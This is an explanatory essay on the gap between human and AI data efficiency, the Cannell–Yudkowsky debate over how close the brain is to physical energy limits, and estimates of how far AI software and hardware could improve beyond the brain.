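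Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of training text and unlimited computation. With ordinary settings, larger models and more passes through the text eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised it. The researchers prevented this with weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters back towards zero, and found that the best amount was 30 times the usual amount. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By extending the trend to unlimited computation, they estimated that this combination would need about a fifth as much data as the ordinary method to reach the same loss. A single model an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept most of the benefit of averaging.

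Other researchers generate additional training text from existing text. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one when given the other. They used this model to write new documents on the same subjects, which they added to the training text. Models trained on the mixture gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

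These results confirm that today's usual training wastes data, and they undermine the idea that the Chinchilla formula marks a limit. They also fit Knoche's expectation that developers will save data by using more computation. But even with a fivefold saving, models would still need at least 10,000 times as many words as people do. We can't multiply the savings from separate experiments, because some of the methods may be reducing the same waste. Kim and colleagues' own projections suggest that the savings at 200 million tokens would last at the trillions that developers use, but this is uncertain.

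### Teaching a trained model something new

Dwarkesh's best argument against the evolutionary explanation is that even after pretraining, models need far more teaching than people do to learn a new skill. If the trillions of tokens only brought a model to the point where a person starts, it should then learn each further skill as quickly as a person does. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Yet developers, he says, pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for jobs such as turning old documents into polished Word files.

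He infers this from what developers buy, but they may buy more than the minimum because they value reliability highly. Kim and colleagues tested the point directly by training a pretrained model further on mathematics. With their methods, the model needed about 17 times less data than with ordinary training. So some of the data needed for each added skill is due to the way developers usually train, though nobody has shown that the rest is.

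Knoche replies instead that the fair comparison with an educated adult is in-context learning, which often lets a frontier model pick up a new notation from one example or use unfamiliar software after reading the instructions once. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) designed a demanding test of this ability, giving models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the book's benefit came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar, which a human student would also use.

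In-context learning weakens Dwarkesh's claim that models always need far more data for a new skill, but it doesn't replace the kind of learning he has in mind. Knoche himself describes its limits in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. A model can take in only so much at once and has trouble finding the right detail among millions of tokens. He also suspects that a model learning in context mostly recombines ideas it already has, while changing its parameters could let it form new ones. When he wrote the post, no frontier model could keep learning by changing its parameters after training.

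People can keep learning new things without losing what they already know, an ability called continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dwarkesh has called AI's lack of it a "huge huge problem", and Sutskever agrees that it matters. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen (2026) describes a growing sense that it is one of the areas where people are furthest ahead of AI. Nobody knows whether the brain learns this way because of a special algorithm, its size, or both. Its size could help by leaving room for new learning without overwriting the old.

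### From one graphics card to a long wait

Byrnes, Knoche and another writer, Yarrow Bouchard, draw very different conclusions about AGI. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that a human-level system that thinks at human speed would need "something like one consumer gaming GPU" (graphics card), even for training from scratch. If he is right, governments couldn't control who builds AGI by tracking large data centres.

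The guess fits Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, since a top gaming card's roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is within his range. Memory is a bigger difficulty, because a card with 32 gigabytes can store at most 64 billion 4-bit numbers, and the brain has more than a thousand times as many synapses. For the guess to hold, Byrnes would have to be right that an AGI needs far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. He says his estimate rests mainly on his views about which computations the brain performs and only a little on how much data people need, so showing that AI needs less data than it seems to wouldn't refute him.

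Knoche expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card could provide. Most known methods of saving data, including world models, imagined practice, repetition and artificial text, use extra computation. The cellular automata saved both data and computation, and a method nobody has found yet might do the same. Knoche also allows that a trained AGI might be small enough to run on one card.

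*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists six basic problems that researchers would have to solve, including data efficiency, continual learning and reliability. Bouchard thinks language models have made no progress on any of them, and that nobody can predict when researchers will solve them. The claim of no progress is hard to defend for data efficiency, given the experiments with limited text and how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games. But none of these results shows a model coming close to learning a whole language from as few words as a child hears.

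Knoche at first called Byrnes's and Bouchard's conclusions nearly opposite, but changed the wording after Byrnes objected that the two were compatible. A missing algorithm could take decades to find and still run on a cheap computer. We can't infer when someone will find the algorithm, or how much computation it will use, from the fact that people need less data than AI.

Dwarkesh's practical conclusion is more moderate than his title suggests. A model that learns inefficiently can still be very profitable, because its developer trains it once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. He expects the gap to matter most in jobs where people keep meeting problems nobody could have prepared them for.

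### Experiments that could decide it

Byrnes thinks a fair comparison with a teenage driver would give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving a real car. He believes no existing algorithm would become a competent driver this way, and that companies would have done this long ago if it worked. Knoche replies that the resulting network might be too large for a car's computer. He gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is about 600 times as long as 30 hours, so much of Byrnes's point would hold even if the program succeeded.

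A cheaper experiment would train models on 100 million words with ever more parameters and computation, using strong weight decay and the other methods for limited data. If their abilities kept improving towards a child's, size and computation would explain much of the gap, as Knoche expects. If the improvement levelled off early, as it has so far in published work, that would strengthen the case for a missing algorithm or priors. A new algorithm that did well on the same text with little computation would support Byrnes's view.

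Evolution's contribution is harder to isolate, because nobody can raise a person without it. But researchers could limit a network's head start to what a genome can hold. They could train one system on as much data as they liked, compress what it learned about learning into 750 megabytes or less, and use that to set up a new network. They would then train the new network on only as much language as a child gets. If it learned to talk, a compact inheritance would be enough to explain why children need so few words. If every attempt failed, that would be weaker evidence against that explanation, since the researchers might have compressed the wrong things.

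## How much room there is above the brain

Even if engineers worked out how people learn from so little, the brain might not be the best that a machine could do. Flapping Airplanes calls the brain a floor for AI, not a ceiling. But Jacob Cannell, a programmer who works on neural networks and graphics chips, argued in a 2022 essay on LessWrong that the brain's hardware is already close to the limits of what an ordinary kind of computer could do with the same energy. Physicists and AI researchers on the forum spent much of the following year debating whether he was right, and whether it would matter for AI if he was.

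### Half a million times

Cannell's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in late 2021 that the brain is "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit". Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Yudkowsky compared the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP. The enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, and evolution had more than 1.5 billion years to perfect it. He wrote that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane before it can fire again, and he took this as a sign of great waste.

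The passage contains no calculation, but Carlsmith's figures lead to a similar number. By Landauer's bound, a 20-watt brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an ideal computer would erase about ten bits for each, then

7 × 10²¹ / (10¹⁵ × 10) = 700,000

or nearly six orders of magnitude. The answer is as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's operations. With 10¹⁷ operations per second, the gap shrinks to 7,000, and with 10¹³ it grows to 70 million.

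### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks this comparison uses a standard that no practical computer could meet. Landauer's minimum is about 0.018 electronvolts per bit at room temperature (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Heat constantly jostles the parts of any device, and a bit held by so little energy would flip at random about half the time. In Cannell's model, the chance of an error is roughly

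error probability = e^(−E / kT)

where E is the energy used for the bit and kT is about 0.026 electronvolts. At 0.1 electronvolts, the device fails about once in 50 operations. At one electronvolt, it fails about twice in 10¹⁷. A reliable bit therefore costs around 50 times the minimum.

He also argues that a synapse does much more work than a switch. When a spike arrives, the synapse in effect multiplies the signal by its own strength, using charged particles whose number varies randomly. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of particles, so β bits of precision take about 2^(2β) particles, and eight bits take 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is 35,000 times the minimum energy for erasing ten bits, so this step alone would account for most of Yudkowsky's gap.

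The last part of the argument concerns wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on to the next and uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to do so. He estimates that the brain contains 10⁹ metres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and that it carries 10 bits per second on average:

10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

The synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell takes the brain's power to be about 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size that works in the conventional way.

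Ten bits per second looks too high. At Lennie's estimate of one spike every six seconds, each spike would have to carry about 60 bits, and experiments have usually found a few. A lower figure would reduce the energy the wiring needs and make the brain look less efficient.

The answer mattered to Cannell because it affects how fast AI could progress. If computers could become a million times more efficient than the brain, they might keep improving for two decades after matching it, or make the same gains much sooner with AI's help. If the brain is near the limit, little improvement will be left once computers match it. He presented this as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI slightly smarter than people quickly makes itself vastly more efficient.

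### The objections from physics

A LessWrong writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil pointed out that a device can use a full electronvolt to hold a bit securely and then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only Landauer's minimum has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell had cited the physicist Michael Frank for the higher energy figure, but Frank goes on to explain in the same paper how a device could recover the energy.

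DaemonicSigil also denied that multiplication requires large numbers of particles. A digital circuit represents each number exactly, and discarding two 8-bit numbers after multiplying them dissipates at least 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of 6,500. Cannell answered that this leaves out the circuit. A real 8-bit multiplier has about 10,000 switches joined by some 100,000 pieces of wire, all of which lose energy in a conventional computer. Both figures can be right, because DaemonicSigil's is a limit set by physics and Cannell's is an estimate for a particular kind of machine.

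Yudkowsky doubted that a synapse is near a physical limit. It releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one signal and then collects them again, and thousands of ions also cross the membrane. Cannell replied that the synapse also stores its strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, which takes more precision than passing on a spike. Yudkowsky said this didn't explain why the synapse needs 10,000 molecules. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement that could settle the question, because neuroscientists don't know how much of a synapse's activity contributes to thinking.

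The claim about wiring did worst. Moving a bit isn't the same as erasing it, and DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Ordinary cables also break Cannell's rule. One reader noted that a network cable can carry 10 billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres, with 2 to 5 watts of power at each end:

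(4 to 10 watts) / (2 × 10¹⁰ bits per second × 10¹¹ nanometres) = 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre

That is 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's 10⁻¹⁹. Another reader, spxtr, calculated the losses in a thick coaxial cable and also found them below the supposed minimum.

Cannell replied that his rule accurately predicts the energy used by the tiny wires inside chips. He is right, and wires that small are the relevant ones, because 86 billion network cables would not fit in a skull. But the agreement may come from the voltages and shapes that chip designers use. One way to avoid these losses is to send signals as light. A thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a way to develop optical links that would use about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit at any distance on a chip, which is less than Cannell's wires would use beyond about 6 to 60 thousandths of a millimetre. Cannell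 guessed that such links could replace about half of a chip's wiring and perhaps halve its energy use.

Cannell made a weaker argument about heat. Using a formula for objects that lose heat only by radiation, he calculated that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its width would reach about 1,180 kelvins. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that blood cools the brain and that fans or liquids cool chips. Cannell said he had meant the figure only as a starting point and that his main conclusions didn't depend on it.

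In April 2023 a reader offered a $250 prize for checking Cannell's physics. The contest drew more than a hundred technical comments, and in July Steven Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil won $150 each. Cannell paid part of the prize money. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, judged only whether people had contributed new technical arguments. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but he now thought the model of wires was probably invalid. He still found much of Cannell's writing on trade-offs in computer design sensible.

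Cannell also agreed that he should always have written "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, his claim is about how engineers build computers now and will for some time, and it may be roughly right. It doesn't show that physics prevents a machine from using far less energy than a brain.

### Counting what a brain learns

The size of the gap also depends on what the brain is supposed to be doing with its energy. Takahashi and Hayashi propose counting the bits of structure that a learner acquires about its environment and dividing by the energy it uses. For a learner that keeps reusing the same memory, they derive the limit

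bits learned ≤ heat released / (kT × ln 2)

which allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. They call it a conceptual yardstick far beyond any current hardware.

A brain that runs on 20 watts for twenty years uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ joules, enough to learn some 4 × 10³⁰ bits at this limit. Cannell estimates that all the brain's synapses together store about 10¹⁵ bits. By this measure, the brain is more than fifteen orders of magnitude from the limit, compared with Yudkowsky's six. The size of the gap depends on what is counted, and this measure leaves out everything the brain does besides storing what it learns, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky was too cautious.

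Takahashi and Hayashi also show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. A machine supplied with blank memory from outside can copy information into it while releasing almost no heat, so it will seem to beat Landauer's limit if nobody counts the energy used to blank the memory. Anyone who claims a huge gain in efficiency therefore has to include that energy.

### What energy costs

Byrnes had a more basic objection, which holds even if all of Cannell's physics is right. He imagined an AI that performs as well as a person but uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost

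20 kilowatts × $0.10 = $2 an hour

The federal minimum wage in the United States is $7.25 an hour. Supplying a brain's 20 watts would cost less than $20 a year at the same electricity price, so a machine could use much more energy than a brain before the electricity bill mattered to an employer.

The chips would cost more than the electricity. Twenty kilowatts is enough for about 20 high-end chips. If each costs $30,000 and runs continuously for five years, they add nearly $14 an hour, which brings the total to about $16. This is still less than many office workers earn. Byrnes expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity to power them.

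Cannell largely agreed, but he pointed out that energy would limit how many such machines could exist. He put the world's electricity production at less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. He also said that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply. These are good reasons to expect energy to affect the number and cost of AI systems, but they don't limit how intelligent any one system could be.

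Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same point about size in a reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Even if nobody can build a computer more efficient than a brain, someone could build a computer as large as a factory. The human brain had to be small enough for birth and use little enough energy for a forager to feed it, but a data centre doesn't have these limits.

Differences among people also suggest that energy use and ability are only loosely related. Adults' brains differ in power use by a few watts, yet some mathematicians prove theorems that most people couldn't prove in a lifetime.

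### Speed, size and copies

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed the main hardware advantages of machines, along with others that come from being able to copy and edit software. The middle columns of this table give facts about brains and computers. The last column gives what else must be true for each advantage to make a system more intelligent.

| Advantage | Brain | Machine | Further assumption |
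|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each step | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Chips complete billions of steps a second | Memory can keep up, and more steps lead to better answers |
| Speed of signals | At most about 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light | Tasks benefit from a larger machine working as one |
| Size | Must fit in a skull | Can fill a building | Larger networks keep gaining abilities |
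| Copying | Every person has to learn from the beginning | A copy takes minutes | Many copies can divide the work |
| Shared learning | Through speech, writing and example | Copies can pool changes to their parameters | Pooling preserves what each copy learned |
| Working memory | About four items at a time | Hundreds of thousands of tokens | The system can find and combine the right items |

Fast signals allow a machine to be large and still work as a unit. Suppose one part of a system has to send a signal to another and receive a reply within a hundredth of a second. The two parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart if signals travel at 120 metres per second, and at most 1,500 kilometres apart if they travel at the speed of light.

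Cannell explained that a faster chip doesn't necessarily run a brain-sized network faster. In 2022 a developer would have needed about 1,000 graphics chips to store such a network, and those chips would have run 1,000 copies at roughly human speed, not one copy 1,000 times faster. Hardware that keeps memory and computation together, as the brain does, would avoid this problem. Cannell estimates that such hardware could run a brain-sized network 1,000 times faster than a brain, using about 10 kilowatts. He expects speed to be the most important advantage of digital minds.

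A faster mind of the same quality would reach the same conclusions sooner. It could do a century's worth of reading before a meeting, but it would still have to wait for a crop to grow or a drug trial to finish. Speed might also make different methods possible. One of Cannell's critics compared this to calculating a sine. A computer that must answer in two steps needs an enormous table of stored answers, but with 200 steps it can use a short formula. Neurons are so slow that the brain has to recognise a face in perhaps a hundred steps, so evolution could not have used a method that takes a million.

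Researchers disagree most about how much greater size would help. Byrnes expects that an AI with three times as much cortex as a human could hold richer ideas in mind at once and notice connections that people miss. He asked Cannell why the growth from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's would have led to language if further growth would lead to nothing new. Cannell replied that language was a rare kind of change because it let each person learn from everyone who had lived before, and that a bigger brain wouldn't bring about another by itself. He also thought that a developer with a fixed budget would do better to run a smaller network faster.

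Biology offers some support for his caution. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice as many as a person, but nobody has seen signs that it does science. Among people, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Greater size may still help, since artificial networks have gained many abilities as developers enlarged them, though usually with more training data as well.

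Copying needs the fewest assumptions, since companies already run thousands of copies of each popular model. A thousand copies can answer a thousand customers at once, but they may be much less than a thousand times as good at one hard problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes and some steps have to wait for others. Shared learning also exists in a limited form. During training, developers give different text to thousands of chips, combine the adjustments each chip calculates, and apply the result to every copy. No group of people can do this. But combining skills that separate copies have learned over weeks of different work is harder, and one skill can damage another.

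The benefit of a larger working memory is also unclear. Cannell observed that GPT-4 wasn't limited to a few items, as people are, but didn't seem to gain much from this. Newer models can take in far more text, but they still have the trouble Knoche described with finding details.

### How far software could improve

None of this covers better algorithms. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that better software could let a developer get about 13 orders of magnitude more from the same computation. They describe the research note, from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, as rough.

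They start from the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime's learning. They compare this with a hypothetical future model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP, which they call GPT-6 (the note is older than GPT-6 Astra). If the model's computation is as useful as the brain's, its training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's learning. They then add 4 to 12 orders for improvements beyond the brain:

5 + (4 to 12) = 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13

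Several arguments suggest that intelligence could go beyond the human brain. The brain has a huge number of synapses for the amount of experience it gets, so a smaller network with more experience might use the same computation better. People spend little of their lives studying, and much of what they study is badly explained. Evolution searched blindly and had to build brains from living cells. People also differ greatly in ability, which suggests that the typical brain isn't the best possible one.

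These arguments are hard to turn into a number. Thirteen years of school at 1,000 hours a year is about an eighth of a child's waking life up to 18. Cutting out everything else would reduce the time by at most a factor of eight, and children surely learn something useful outside school. The remaining orders of magnitude would have to come from better teaching and better algorithms, and nobody has measured how much either could contribute.

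The first five orders of magnitude are uncertain too. The gap shrinks to less than three if the comparison starts from Grok 4 instead of the hypothetical GPT-6, and Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain could raise or lower it by two more. The comparison also leaves out evolution's contribution to human learning.

Taken literally, a gain of 13 orders of magnitude means that training which now takes 10²⁹ FLOP would take 10¹⁶, which one high-end chip could do in about ten seconds. If the system still had to learn from 40 trillion tokens, it could use only 250 operations on each, while today's large models use hundreds of billions. So the full gain would be possible only if the system also learned from far less text.

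Davidson and Tom Houlden used an estimate of this kind in a 2025 paper on how quickly AI might improve once it can do AI research itself. They guessed about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years' progress in under a year. In their model, the limit determines when the acceleration has to stop.

A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the forum version of that paper, complained in the comments that it contains no real evidence about this limit, although the limit determines how big the explosion can get. Davidson replied that he had asked various people how efficiency could improve beyond the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. He had raised the estimate after a reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements were possible. He agreed that the true uncertainty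 is much wider than the model's range, and pointed out that the paper calls these estimates especially speculative.

Defenders of the high figures note that the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Another participant answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. Their progress is therefore weak evidence of how far engineers can improve on something that already works well.

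The estimate also concerns what is eventually possible, not what AI researchers (human or artificial) could find soon. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* expects the first AI systems that match people at AI research to be more numerous and think faster than human researchers, but to generalise less well and need more data. They will rely heavily on what people have written about current methods. When such a system discovers a new method, it will have no textbooks to learn from, so it may understand the method less well than a person would.

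### Where machines are already ahead

Machines already exceed the human level in some abilities. In 2009 a chess program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Its results corresponded to a higher rating than any person has ever held. A phone uses a few watts, less than the brain, so a machine can play chess better than a person while using less power.

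Machines also outperform people in other ways. A calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, which no biologist can do by thought alone. A large language model can answer questions in dozens of languages and on more subjects than one person could study. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so the room above the brain isn't limited to calculation and memory.

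Each of these is an existence proof only for the ability it demonstrates. Pocket Fritz, for example, couldn't play draughts. Evolution never selected people for chess or long multiplication, so it was easy to build machines that beat the brain at them. It has been harder to build machines that surpass people at things evolution did select for, such as walking over rough ground or folding laundry with two hands. A machine can combine abilities that no person has together, since a language model can call a chess program or a calculator. It is still unknown whether anyone can build a system that exceeds people at everything they do, including learning a new job from a few weeks' experience.
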